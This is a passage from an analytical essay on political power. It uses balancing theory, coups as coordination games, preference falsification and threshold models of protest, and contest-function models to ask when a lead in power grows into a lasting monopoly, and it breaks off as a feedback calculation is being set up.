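In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz starts from the fact that no central government stands over states. Each state has to look after its own safety, and the strongest state is the one most able to threaten the others. A weaker state should therefore join the weaker side (balancing) rather than the strongest state (bandwagoning), if it is free to choose. Its allies there will value it more, and it will be safer, provided that the coalition is strong enough to deter an attack. A state can also balance by building up its own arms. A balance of power can form this way even if no state wants one.

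This reverses step 2, since a lead now drives others away. Suppose three bands have 50, 30 and 30 fighters. If one of the smaller bands helps the largest destroy the other, it is left alone with a partner that outnumbers it, and nobody can make that partner share the spoils. If the two smaller bands stand together, they have 60 fighters against 50, and afterwards neither can dominate the other.

A single farmer's choice will hardly affect which band wins, so he may as well join the likely winner and enjoy its protection, but a band of 30 can change the result. Individuals could therefore drift towards the leader, as Nozick expected, while organisations combine against it. Whether the leader gained a lasting monopoly would depend on which happened faster.

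Waltz did not expect rivals to balance against the strongest in every contest. When politicians compete to lead a party, he wrote, they may combine to stop a front-runner, but once someone looks likely to win, nearly all of them support that candidate. The losers can still hope for a share of the rewards, and defeat doesn't endanger them. His theory predicts that force will stay divided between states, but it gives much less reason to expect rivals to prevent a monopoly of rule within a state. But if the losers of a palace struggle face prison or death, they have the same reason to combine as threatened states do.

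### Foraging bands and their upstarts

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued, in a 1993 article and in the book *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), that members of many foraging bands deliberately maintain their equality. In his account, some people in every band would like to dominate the others, and the rest act together to stop them. They begin by criticizing and ridiculing a man who tries to dominate. If that fails, they may ignore his orders, leave him behind, drive him out or kill him. Boehm called this arrangement a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the followers dominate their would-be leaders.

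One of his examples came from Richard Lee's fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari. A man named /Twi had killed three people, and the community ambushed him. As he lay dying, all the men shot poisoned arrows at him, and after his death the women joined the men in stabbing the body with spears. Everybody took part, so no single person was responsible for the killing.

This is a very direct example of successful coordination against a dangerous individual, but the conditions were favourable. A band has a few dozen members who know one another and can talk the matter over beforehand. Every hunter owns a weapon that can kill the strongest man in camp. Olson also expected voluntary order in groups this small, so Boehm's evidence fits his account as well as it fits Friedman's. When the whole band acts together, it can overrule any member. It therefore holds something close to a monopoly of force,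 so force is not really divided, although no person or clique controls the band. Boehm's case shows that people can prevent a monopoly of rule, at least on a small scale.

### What size costs

Ruling more land and more people is also harder. The economist Kenneth Boulding, in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), argued that an organisation's strength falls with distance from its base, and called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose the band of 60 loses the equivalent of five fighters for each day's march from home. After two days it can only match a band of 50 defending its own ground, and any farther away it should lose. If it first absorbs another band of 50, however, it can march twelve days before its strength falls to that level. Distance therefore stops a leader's expansion only if nearby conquests add less strength than it takes to hold them.

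Rulers lose more through poor information and delegation. Villagers hide grain from a tax collector who doesn't know the fields, and officials send the capital the news it wants to hear. Oliver Williamson, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), modelled a business in which each level carries out only part of what the level above intends. If the share is nine-tenths, a chief with four levels below him gets about two-thirds of what he wanted. In an armed organisation, a subordinate strong enough to hold a distant province for the ruler may also be strong enough to keep it for himself. The Tang emperor Xuanzong gave the general An Lushan command of three frontier regions, and in 755 An Lushan marched on the capital with their troops.

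These costs limit how far a ruler's monopoly extends, just as the costs of managers and carts limited the baker's, and they help explain why the world has many states. But a ruler who can't profitably expand across the mountains may still face no rival on his own side.

### Bargains under threat

Rivals may also survive because fighting wastes what they are fighting over. The political scientist James Fearon set out the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two bands dispute 100 farms. The stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 farms in the fighting. The stronger band can then expect 50 farms' worth from war (60 minus 10) and the weaker 30 (40 minus 10). Any division that gives the stronger band between 50 and 70 farms leaves both better off than war.

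Fearon asked why wars happen even though such a bargain exists. One of his answers is that each side knows its own strength best and has reason to exaggerate it. Another is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain.

Bargaining can keep a weak party alive without keeping it equal. If the stronger band's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, the acceptable divisions give it between 70 and 90 farms, and it collects the difference without a battle. If the additional farms feed additional fighters, its chance rises again before the next bargain. A leader could reach a monopoly this way in instalments, each of which its rival prefers to war. (The weaker side may fight harder than its size suggests, which Jack Hirshleifer called the paradox of power.)

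A growing band can promise to leave its neighbours alone, but nobody will be able to hold it to the promise once it has grown. Because of this commitment problem, its rivals may prefer to fight early, while they can still win. Suppose a leader has 40 fighters and four other bands have 25 each. Together the four outnumber the leader's band by 100 to 40. If it absorbs one of them, the other three still lead by 75 to 65. If it absorbs a second, it leads by 90 to 50, and it is too late for the last two to combine. Each band would also rather let the others do the fighting, and every fighter who deserts to the likely winner leaves them less time. Their greater combined strength keeps power divided only if they can agree on who will risk losses to stop the leader, and act on that agreement, before the second band falls.

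## The case that power rests on expectations

A chief can't single-handedly force 60 fighters to guard him, so his force consists of their willingness to obey, and each of them obeys partly because the others do. The others will kill a guard who mutinies alone, but nobody is left to punish the guards if all 60 mutiny together. Kuran traces the idea that rulers depend on what people are seen to support back to David Hume's essays of the 1740s. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) treated institutions of all kinds as stabilized sets of expectations, which can be reliable for years and then fail suddenly. On this view, even a monopoly of rule that looks total can end within days.

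### Officers who want to be on the winning side

Soldiers feel this problem most sharply during a coup, when they may have only hours to decide whom to obey. To study how they decide, the political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled a list of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 for *Seizing Power* (2014). He also drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants, mainly to reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Most officers care more about ending up on the winning side without firing on fellow soldiers than about which side wins.

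Suppose two colonels each command a battalion in the capital. One prefers the government and the other prefers the plotters. Each scores 3 if both battalions back his preferred side, 2 if both back the other side, and 0 if they fight each other. The loyal colonel will join the coup once he thinks his colleague is more than 60 per cent likely to join. The plotters can therefore win him over by raising his estimate of that chance, without changing his opinion of the government.

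The officers' politics still matter in this example, because each colonel follows his own wishes when both put the chance between 40 and 60 per cent. Expectations override politics only when one side already looks likely to win, so plotters try to look that way from the start. Singh calls this "making a fact", as Sutton (2016) reports in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book.

Singh contrasted his theory with two older ones. The "battle" account holds that the side with better tactics and more strength wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) associates this account with Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups. The "election" account holds that the side with more support for its cause wins. Plotters often seize the radio station, which the battle account can explain as a way to cut the government off from its troops, and the election account as a way to argue their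 case to the nation. But Singh found that plotters mostly use the airtime to announce that they have already won. An officer who doubts the announcement may still go along with the coup if he thinks his colleagues will believe it.

The battle account struggles to explain why coups involve so little fighting. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers told Singh that they were unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause. Jerry Rawlings, a Ghanaian flight lieutenant, once took power with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers. In Moscow in August 1991, by contrast, the plotters included most senior members of the Soviet government and had the Russian parliament surrounded. But Boris Yeltsin kept making speeches inside it while his allies spread reports of desertions. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, called off the assault and soon gave up.

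Most of the officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose, which counts against the election account. They may have said this because sparing one's men sounds better afterwards than having backed a bad cause. A case from 1978 is harder to dismiss. Nearly all of Ghana's senior commanders wanted to be rid of the head of state, General Acheampong, but they needed an excuse to meet without him. Acheampong then sent one of them a letter criticizing the command structure. The recipient used it as a pretext for a series of meetings, and the officers removed Acheampong in his own office without bloodshed. They were able to act on their wish only after each could see that the others shared it.

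### What the coup data can and cannot settle

Singh also found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar gap in 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, though it sorted leaders by membership of the political elite and not strictly by rank. Insiders succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and outsiders in 29 per cent. On Singh's theory, generals do better because they can call meetings and people believe them when they claim the army's support. But Sutton points out that generals may also command more hard power, in which case the battle account would also predict their success. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, finds that the expected chance of success affects whether anyone attempts one. If insiders wait for better odds than outsiders do, that explains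 some of the gap. The success rates are therefore compatible with Singh's theory but give it only weak support, so the argument depends mostly on the case histories.

Orbach thinks the cases are too narrow, since seven of the eight come from one country and the data leave out the many coups before 1950. He offers two counterexamples in which ideology mattered. In July 1944 the German officers who tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues the whole army had joined them. Both sides assumed ordinary soldiers would never follow their generals against Hitler while he lived, and the coup collapsed once it was clear he had survived. In February 1936 rebel officers held much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed to be leaning towards them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and nobody important could support it any longer.

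Singh's theory can explain part of this. A German general who privately despised Hitler still had to take into account soldiers who admired Hitler, so ideology affected how he expected others to act. But the soldiers admired Hitler out of conviction, not because of what they expected other people to do. Expectations in these cases depended on believers, and a ruler who has enough of them is safer than the theory suggests.

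Another difficulty is that it is now much harder to make one broadcast the only news that officers hear. In Turkey's failed coup of 2016, the plotters seized the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan reached the public by phone, crowds surrounded the tanks and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. The case also counts against Singh's view that street protest is unlikely to stop a coup. In Ghana in 1967, according to The Strategy Bridge, plotters controlled the message but still failed when loyal mid-level officers confronted and arrested them.

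### Ten people and one protest

Kuran applies similar reasoning to a whole population and gives private conviction more weight. In his model, people gain from publicly siding with a well-supported party and suffer when they misstate their own views. Suppose that backing a side is worth 10 points times the share of people who back it, and that expressing one's true opinion is worth another 6. A person who detests the government will then oppose it openly only if she expects more than a fifth of the population to do so. At exactly a fifth, opposing it is worth 2 + 6 and supporting it is worth 8. A sincere admirer will oppose it only if he expects more than four-fifths of the population to do so. Everyone in a country could therefore detest the government and still praise it, as long as they all expect less than a fifth of the population to oppose it openly.

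Each person thus has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling had developed models of this kind in the 1970s. In the invented example below, only Ben's threshold changes.

| Person | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ana | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 |
| Clara | 2 | 2 |
| David | 3 | 3 |
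| Eva | 3 | 3 |
| Felix | 5 | 5 |
| Greta | 6 | 6 |
| Hugo | 6 | 6 |
| Ida | 8 | 8 |
| Jan | never | never |
| **Size of protest** | **1** | **9** |

At first Ana protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. Then Ben hears that the police are short of men, decides that one companion is enough, and joins her. Clara joins once there are two protesters. Three are enough for David and Eva, five for Felix, six for Greta and Hugo, and eight for Ida. Only Jan stays at home. If Felix had been slightly more timid and waited for seven protesters, the protest would have stopped at five.

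Nobody in this story has changed their mind about the government. Kuran argued that growing discontent can prepare the way for a revolution but can't start one unless something also changes what people expect of one another, or what they stand to gain or lose by speaking out. As evidence, he cited work by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

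Kuran's model also gives some people more weight than others. A lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district, so a small but influential group can carry out a revolution. If the ten people in the square were colonels, the revolution in the model would closely resemble one of Singh's coups.

### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran had the Iranian revolution in mind when he built the model. Sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study had found the Shah's position very secure, and even Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah could be toppled. Kuran's article appeared in 1989, and by the end of that year the communist governments of Eastern Europe had lost their hold on power about as quickly. In Leipzig, the Monday demonstrations grew from about a thousand people in early September to about 70,000 on 9 October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month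 later. In Czechoslovakia, police beat student marchers in Prague, and within a fortnight the Communist Party agreed to give up its monopoly of power.

Kuran applied his theory to these events in *Now out of never*. By hiding their dislike of their governments, East Europeans had misled everyone, including one another, about how an uprising would fare. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in Moscow, and the signs that Soviet troops would not intervene, made protest less dangerous. Every large crowd then showed people still at home how many others agreed with them. Latecomers said they had long opposed the regime, which encouraged more people to switch sides and made it hard to establish afterwards who had believed what.

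But East Europeans had taken to the streets before. Soviet tanks crushed uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, and the Communist Party there kept power. Eastern Europe that autumn was unusual because most of the governments didn't shoot. The ten people in the example face no soldiers, but an unarmed crowd can't topple a ruler who is willing to fire on it unless his soldiers stop obeying him. In Romania the security forces did fire, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell when the army changed sides. *Uncivil Society* reports a common view that Romania had a coup that year, not a revolution. On the expectations view, the two are hard to separate, because officers judged which side would win partly by the size of the crowds.

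### Explaining a surprise without predicting it

An obvious objection to Kuran's model is that it explains revolutions only after they happen. In the ten-person example, an observer on the day before would have seen much the same square whether Ben's threshold was 1 or 2. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) stresses how much the outcome depends on such small differences, so that identical sparks can have opposite results. If a revolution fails to happen, a defender of the model can always say that the thresholds were wrong for one. Models of this kind may not rule out much, since Macy and Evtushenko list revolutions, crime sprees, audience booing and failed share offerings among the events that researchers have explained with them.

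Kuran (1995) accepted the limitation and argued, in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, that revolutions will continue to surprise observers. If people hide their views from the police, they also hide them from political scientists, so better theories won't make revolutions predictable. The same journal issue carried an article by the sociologist Randall Collins, who had argued years earlier that the Soviet empire was overextended and would decline. Collins's success doesn't refute Kuran, because one can forecast that an empire will weaken over several decades without knowing which week its subjects will stop obeying.

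The theory does predict the conditions under which surprises should occur. *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, a Project Syndicate article written during the Arab uprisings of 2011, says to expect them wherever repression keeps people from stating their political preferences openly. Kuran would be wrong if sudden collapses were as common in countries where people speak freely, or if private opinion before a collapse usually matched public opinion. Researchers can check the second point with surveys designed to measure concealed opinion. Until they do so in a particular country, a sudden collapse there is only weak evidence for Kuran, since a ruler who could no longer pay his troops might fall just as fast.

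### From coups to society at large

The essayist Richard Ngo extends Singh's and Kuran's reasoning from moments of crisis to everyday politics. People in institutions reward and punish one another for following norms, so each has to guess which norms the others will enforce, and the guesses of powerful people matter most. Ngo calls the result a "consensus of power", the set of norms that are common knowledge among the elite, meaning that everyone in the elite knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. An editor may drop a story she thinks is worth printing if she expects her colleagues to shun her for running it, and they would do so partly because they fear being shunned themselves. Such a norm can survive even if most of the people who enforce it dislike it.

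Ngo's main example is the rapid spread of progressive norms through American institutions in the 2010s, which had no obvious leader. A smaller example is the Democratic Party's change of candidate in 2024. On Ngo's account, many leading Democrats wanted President Biden to stand aside, but none wanted to speak first. His poor performance in a televised debate gave them a shared signal, and criticism then spread quickly. Ngo argues that a conspiracy strong enough to remove Biden would have picked a more electable successor than Vice President Harris, whereas a leaderless group would settle on the most prominent candidate. But organized plotters might have chosen Harris too, since Biden endorsed her and she could take over the campaign's funds.

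One reader objected that elites have long acted in concert because the same universities trained them, and that scholars in the humanities have studied this for generations. If editors and officials sincerely share the beliefs they learned as students, they will act alike without watching one another, and their consensus will not suddenly flip. Another reader objected to Ngo's word for those who uphold the consensus, "apparatchiks", because Soviet officials drew their power from a party apparatus, while Western activists draw theirs from people who associate freely. A third pointed out that the elites who gave in to some activist demands never took demands for outright communism seriously, so material interests must have limited what the consensus could become.

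Ngo concedes that the idea still lacks a precise definition and that threshold models fit it poorly. These models give people only two options and leave out both the momentum of recent changes and people's tendency to watch mostly those around them. An observer of a coup can at least see who joined which side and when, but it is much harder to tell across a whole society whether people agree with their colleagues or fear them.

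### Monopolies that can unravel

The expectations view supports much of the five-step argument. A small lead can snowball, and a rumour can start the process just as an extra battalion can. Kuran also supplies a motive for step 3, the suppression of rivals. Revolutionary leaders have just watched their predecessor's support vanish, and they fear that a movement against them would be equally hard to stop. This helps explain why they repress even people who risked their lives for the revolution.

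The disagreement is over step 5. If people's private wishes haven't changed, the process that built the monopoly can reverse, and neither the ruler nor his enemies can easily tell how easily he could lose power. In most of Eastern Europe, only the monopoly of rule collapsed, and the army and police took orders from somebody else.

But private wishes may change over time. According to *Private Truths and Public Lies*, Living Economics' summary of Kuran's later book, private opinion eventually turns against ideas that nobody defends in public, since people may never think of an objection they have never heard. A regime that lasts long enough could therefore turn pretended support into real support.

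A brittle monopoly can still last for decades, because mutual fear can persist that long if nothing gives people a reason to change what they expect of one another. In 1987 Gordon Tullock cited Albania and North Korea as horrendously inefficient regimes that survive as long as their elites stay united. Albania's communists lost power in 1992, but North Korea's ruling family held on for decades more.

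## Does an early lead grow? What the models show

When a band of 60 fighters faces a band of 50, the ten extra fighters guarantee victory if the larger band always wins, but they make little difference if luck and terrain matter more than numbers. Economists model this with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the resources each puts into a conflict. (*Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, likens these formulas to the production functions that relate a factory's output to its inputs.) Most models use one of two formulas, and the choice between them largely determines whether the weaker side keeps fighting or gives up.

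### Ratios and differences

Gordon Tullock, whose theory of revolution came up earlier, introduced the ratio form. If the two sides commit C₁ and C₂ fighters, the first side's chance of winning is

p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

The exponent m measures how much outnumbering the enemy helps a side win. A side with twice as many fighters as its enemy wins two times in three if m is 1, and four times in five if m is 2.

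The difference form depends only on the gap between the two sides:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C₁ − C₂)))

Here k plays the same role as m. The two formulas can give nearly the same result for one fight and different results for another, as the table shows for m = 2 and k = 0.04.

| Fighters | Larger side wins (ratio form) | Larger side wins (difference form) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 against 10 | 80% | 60% |
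| 60 against 50 | 59% | 60% |
| 600 against 590 | 51% | 60% |
| 60 against 0 | 100% | 92% |

Neither column is right for every fight. Ten extra fighters surely matter more in a brawl of 30 people than in a battle of 1,200, which favours the ratio form. But the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued for taking the difference form seriously. One of his reasons concerns the bottom row. A side that doesn't resist seldom loses everything, because the victor must still spend effort finding the spoils and carrying them off. He thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and weapons never lose their effect, and the difference form suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

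His other reason was his belief that an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. In the difference form, each extra fighter is worth more than the last until the two sides are level, and less after that. In the ratio form with m = 2, the value of an extra fighter starts to fall once a band facing 50 enemies has 29 fighters. Hirshleifer cited Trevor Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which found that the turning point was generally close to equal strength. Dupuy attributed the small gap from equality to the German army's greater effectiveness, unit for unit.

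### Close rivals race and distant ones give up

In the difference form with k = 1, a side with power x beats a side with power y with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(x−y)). A small increase in x raises p at the rate p(1 − p), and several later models depend on this result.

| Lead (x − y) | Leader's chance of winning | Gain per unit from a little more power |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
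| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |

The side that is behind gains as much from added power as the leader does, since one side's chances rise by as much as the other's fall. Suppose a unit of power costs 0.15 of the prize. When the sides are level, both have a reason to buy more. When one leads by 2 units, neither does, because the leader is already fairly safe and the follower would have to buy a great deal to improve its chances much.

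Hirshleifer worked out a case in which the weaker party makes no effort at all. One side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, each unit of effort costs 1, and k is 0.04. The keener side commits about 66 units and gets 93.3 per cent of the prize, while the other commits none and still gets 6.7 per cent. These shares can also be read as each side's probability of winning the whole prize.

This can't happen under the ratio form. If one side commits nothing, the other can take the whole prize with the smallest possible force and has no reason to send more. But the first side would then gain by fighting so small a force. An extra fighter can even be worth more to the weaker side. With m = 1 and forces of 90 and 20, one more fighter adds about 0.7 percentage points to the weaker side's chances and less than 0.2 to the stronger side's. Choosing the ratio form therefore partly assumes that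 the weak resist, while choosing the difference form partly assumes that they submit.

### Why the poorer side may catch up

An early lead does not always grow. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position. His explanation was that they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

In an invented example, a village of 70 people and a village of 30 dispute a common harvest. Each person either farms, which adds one sack to the harvest, or fights. The villages then divide all the sacks according to the ratio form. If m is 1, each village does best, given what the other does, by sending out 25 fighters, which is about a third of the large village and five-sixths of the small one. The remaining 50 people grow 50 sacks and each village takes 25, so the small village gets half of the income with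 30 per cent of the people.

The small village can do this because a sack missing from the common harvest hurts both villages equally, whichever one failed to grow it. It therefore loses less by neglecting its fields than it would if it had to live on what it grew. But its advantage shrinks as fighting becomes more decisive.

| Decisiveness (m) | Fighters from the large village | Fighters from the small village | Harvest | Large village's share |
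|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 33 | 30 | 37 | 55% |
| 4 | 38 | 30 | 32 | 71% |

At m = 2 the small village has no more people to send. At m = 4 the large village gets slightly more than the 70 per cent it started with, so its lead has begun to grow. This matches Hirshleifer's general result that the richer side increases its lead only when conflict is decisive enough. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) found support for the paradox in laboratory experiments.

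The poorer side can also be too poor for the paradox to work. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* model two nations fighting over something neither yet owns. If a mine is worth 100 and m is 1, each nation does best to spend 25 on the war. As long as both can afford that, they have equal chances, even if one is ten times as rich. If the poorer nation has only 9, it spends all 9, and the richer one spends 21 and wins seven times in ten. Small bands in a valley may well be in this position when a rival wants all their land, because the land is worth far more than a band can raise in a season.

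### When anarchy can last

Fighters need food, so the land a band wins this year helps determine how many fighters it can send next year. Suppose the bands hold land in the ratio 60 to 50, or 1.2 to 1, and both put the same share of it into fighting. If each year's fighting divides the land again by the ratio form, next year's ratio is this year's ratio raised to the power m. If m is one-half, the lead shrinks to 1.10 after one year and 1.05 after two. If m is 1, the lead stays the same. If m is 2, it grows to 1.44, 2.07, 4.30 and 18.5, and after four years the leader has about 95 per cent of the valley.

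Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, reached a similar condition. He argued that anarchy, where people take and guard resources with no higher authority over them, can be orderly, with everyone balancing work against fighting. It lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. Otherwise it may turn into a hierarchy or dissolve into a state with no structure, which he called "amorphy", so the breakdown of anarchy need not produce a monopoly.

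In the dispute about protective agencies, Nozick's spiral of customers leaving the weaker agency depends on strength being highly decisive, while Friedman's world of 10,000 agencies requires that it isn't. On Hirshleifer's account, either could be right, depending on the place and period. Castles and mountain passes make strength less decisive, and siege guns that knock down castle walls make it more decisive.

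But Hirshleifer treated each contender as a single decision-maker. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) replaced them with groups whose members decide for themselves how much to fight, and found that anarchy could survive even when m was above 1, although high decisiveness made it less stable. Each member gains from the others' fighting and would rather farm. The free-riding that makes it hard for the weak to resist a leader can therefore also make it hard for the leader to exploit an advantage, unless it has found a way to make its own members fight.

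### A race between the state and everyone else

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models the growth of states using the idea that close rivals race each other. Its two players are an elite that controls the state and a society made up of everyone else. The elite builds up the state's capacity to tax and enforce, while society builds up its own capacity to organise, protest and, if necessary, fight. Both kinds of capacity decline without upkeep, and building them faster takes more resources per unit. In each period the two sides contest the country's income, and the winner takes it all. Luck plays a part, but the side with more capacity is more likely to win, and extra capacity improves the odds most when the two are evenly matched.

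This is not quite enough to make a lead grow. With only two players, a little more power is worth the same to the leader and the follower, so if their costs were also equal, they would build at the same speed and the gap would stay constant. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore added increasing returns. Below a threshold, building capacity costs extra, and the extra cost rises the further a player is below it. For example, to collect its first excise tax, a government has to recruit, train and station officials all over the country, but adding a second tax is much easier.

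The model then has three resting points. If the two sides start close together, both keep building until they reach full capacity, which Acemoglu and Robinson call an inclusive state. If the elite starts well ahead, society's capacity falls to zero and the state becomes despotic. If society starts well ahead, the state's capacity falls to zero, leaving a "weak state". Near the boundary between two of these cases, a small early advantage can determine which kind of state a country ends up with.

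The inclusive state ends up with more capacity than the despotic one, because a despot who has no rival stops building capacity. In this report's terms, an inclusive state has a monopoly of force but not of rule, and its monopoly of force is stronger as a result.

The same pressure can also have opposite effects in different countries. A war that forces a weak state to build an army may make it as strong as society and start a race between them. If the two are already evenly matched, an equally costly war may put the elite too far ahead for society to catch up. Tilly's account of war and taxation should therefore hold in only some countries, depending on how strong society was when the war began.

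Acemoglu and Robinson illustrated the three outcomes with Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro. In 1600 Brandenburg, the core of later Prussia, and the Swiss cantons both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire and had many institutions in common. The Swiss and the Montenegrins both lived in mountains and had a history of clans and feuds. On their account, the three places differed in how strong the state was to begin with. Brandenburg had a fairly centralised one, the Swiss cantons had the beginnings of one, and Montenegro had none. Prussia became despotic, Switzerland inclusive, and Montenegro had no real state until the twentieth century. The comparison fits the model, but Acemoglu and Robinson knew the outcomes when they chose the cases, and it is hard to show independently that the initial differences were small.

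In the despotic outcome, a monopoly can last even if nobody's wants have changed. Suppose an elite got ahead because it alone had cannon, and cannon later became cheap. By then society has let its own capacity lapse. Rebuilding it from nothing is hard, and the first steps would hardly improve society's chances against a state so far ahead. People who hate the regime as much as their grandparents did may sensibly leave it alone. They would need a shock big enough to carry them back across the boundary, such as a lost war that destroyed most of the state's capacity at once.

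### Many contenders

The valley may hold ten bands, or a hundred families that could each try to lead a band. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) extends the analysis to any number of players. Each player inherits a stock of power, which could be weapons, money or connections, and decides how much to add. Power decays without upkeep and has an upper limit, and building it faster takes more resources per unit. The players then compete for a fixed prize, and the difference form for many players gives each one's chance of winning. The coefficient λ plays the role of k.

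Papazyan explains the results by two effects. The Red Queen effect pushes closely matched players to build up power, though none of them gets ahead. It is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. In the discouragement effect, players who are far ahead of or far behind their rivals lose any reason to build. Economists had noticed this second effect earlier in models of firms racing for a patent.

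Together, these effects produce three kinds of stable society. If everybody starts close together, they race until all of them reach the upper limit. If one player starts far ahead, the rest give up and that player becomes a dictator. If a few players are close to one another and well ahead of everyone else, they race among themselves while the others drop out, and the result is an oligarchy. (Everyone can also settle at zero, if power isn't worth acquiring in the first place.)

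*Power Consolidation in Groups*, an earlier draft (Papazyan, 2024), points out that with three or more players, a lead can grow even if power brings no cost advantage. Suppose that λ is 1 and one player is a unit ahead of two equal rivals. The leader wins 58 per cent of the time and each rival 21 per cent. A little more power is worth p(1 − p), where p is the player's chance of winning. That comes to 0.24 for the leader and 0.17 for a rival, so the leader builds faster and the gap widens. With only two players, the two figures would be equal. This is perhaps the simplest support in the literature for step 4 of the argument, that a lead makes further gains more likely, and it does not depend on anyone changing sides.

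Papazyan's main result is that equality becomes unstable in large enough groups. When N players all hold the maximum, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a little more power is worth

λ(N − 1)/N²

Equality is stable only while this exceeds the marginal cost of maintaining one's power. In one of Papazyan's simulations, λ is 4 and that cost is 0.3. The formula gives 1 with two players and 0.306 with twelve, which is just enough, but only 0.284 with thirteen. Players then gain too little from maintaining their power, so they start letting it lapse. Only dictatorships and sufficiently narrow oligarchies remain stable however large the group becomes. Acemoglu and Robinson's despots were weak because they lacked competition, but in this model a dictator grows stronger as the group gets larger, because each powerless person has a tiny chance of winning and those chances add up to a real threat.

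Papazyan concludes that unchecked political competition in a large society concentrates power in a few people, and that present trends towards oligarchy will not correct themselves. This is a strong conclusion for a model that has not been fitted to any country's data and whose results depend heavily on some of its assumptions.

The model assumes that the prize stays the same size however many people compete for it. In an extension, Papazyan finds that equality can survive in large groups if resources grow fast enough with numbers. If the prize grows in proportion to the group, multiplying the formula by N gives λ(N − 1)/N, which rises with N instead of falling. A country of 50 million people usually has more to tax than one of 5 million. Equality in large groups is therefore most fragile when the prize is fixed, such as a single mine or a throne.

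The results also depend on players caring mainly about the near future. Very patient players would all invest enough to reach the maximum, because they expect to enjoy it for a long time, and equality would then be the only stable outcome.

Above all, N counts independent competitors rather than people. Acemoglu and Robinson could describe a whole country with two players because they assumed that society acts as one. If a hundred families can organise as a single party, they are back in a two-player race that they may well keep level, but otherwise each faces the leader alone and gives up. Papazyan leaves coalitions to later work, so the model predicts what happens if rivals don't combine against a leader, but not whether they will.

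It also predicts concentration more than monopoly. An oligarchy of five, each at full strength, is stable because the five keep one another in check.

### Buying support with the proceeds of power

In these models, a lead can grow and last without any change in what people want, which is always a larger share of the prize at a lower cost. But the models leave out most of step 2, because they include contenders but no farmers who could desert one side for another.

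In *Ruling the Roost*, Akerlof, Li and Yeo (2024) built a laboratory game that includes supporters. Six people play for "chickens", which stand for positions of power and lay eggs that the players later exchange for money. Each chicken lives for a limited number of rounds. In every round but the last, the players hold an election for a new chicken, and each player can either stand or vote. The computer picks one voter at random, and that person's vote decides the election. In one version of the game, candidates can promise the deciding voter some of the eggs their chickens have just laid, while in the other they can't make promises.

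If all players cared only about their own eggs, the game with promises should end in complete monopoly. The winner of the first election has eggs to offer and nobody else does, so a promise of one egg would beat any challenger. Knowing this, nobody would run against the first winner, who would take every chicken and give away nothing. The voters would do better as a group if they sometimes backed a candidate with no eggs to offer, to keep up competition, but each of them gains more by taking the egg.

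The results partly supported this. When candidates could make promises, winning a chicken raised a player's likelihood of winning later elections by 12.8 to 15.8 per cent. The most successful of the six players won almost half of the chickens, and the least successful won 2 per cent. Without promises, an early win slightly lowered the chance of later ones, and the most and least successful players won 20 and 13 per cent of the chickens. Akerlof and colleagues could separate the effect of winning from the effect of skill because ties and the first election were decided largely by luck. The players had no reason to admire or believe in a leader, so being able to reward supporters was enough for one win to make later wins more likely.

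But monopoly was far less complete than expected from self-interested players. Akerlof and colleagues called a player who held at least 80 per cent of the living chickens a lord, and lords appeared in 40 per cent of rounds. They faced opposition in 87.7 per cent of elections, although in theory nobody should have stood against them. When a lord lost dominance, 69.9 per cent of the time it was because voters preferred a challenger who had promised them less. Akerlof and colleagues compared this to the resistance that Boehm described among foragers. Resistance in the game carried little risk, though, because lords could not punish anyone for voting against them.

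### An illustration of feedback

A small calculation shows what happens when people also join a leader simply because others have. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real country.

Let s be the share of people who support the leader. Next round's support depends on this round's as follows:

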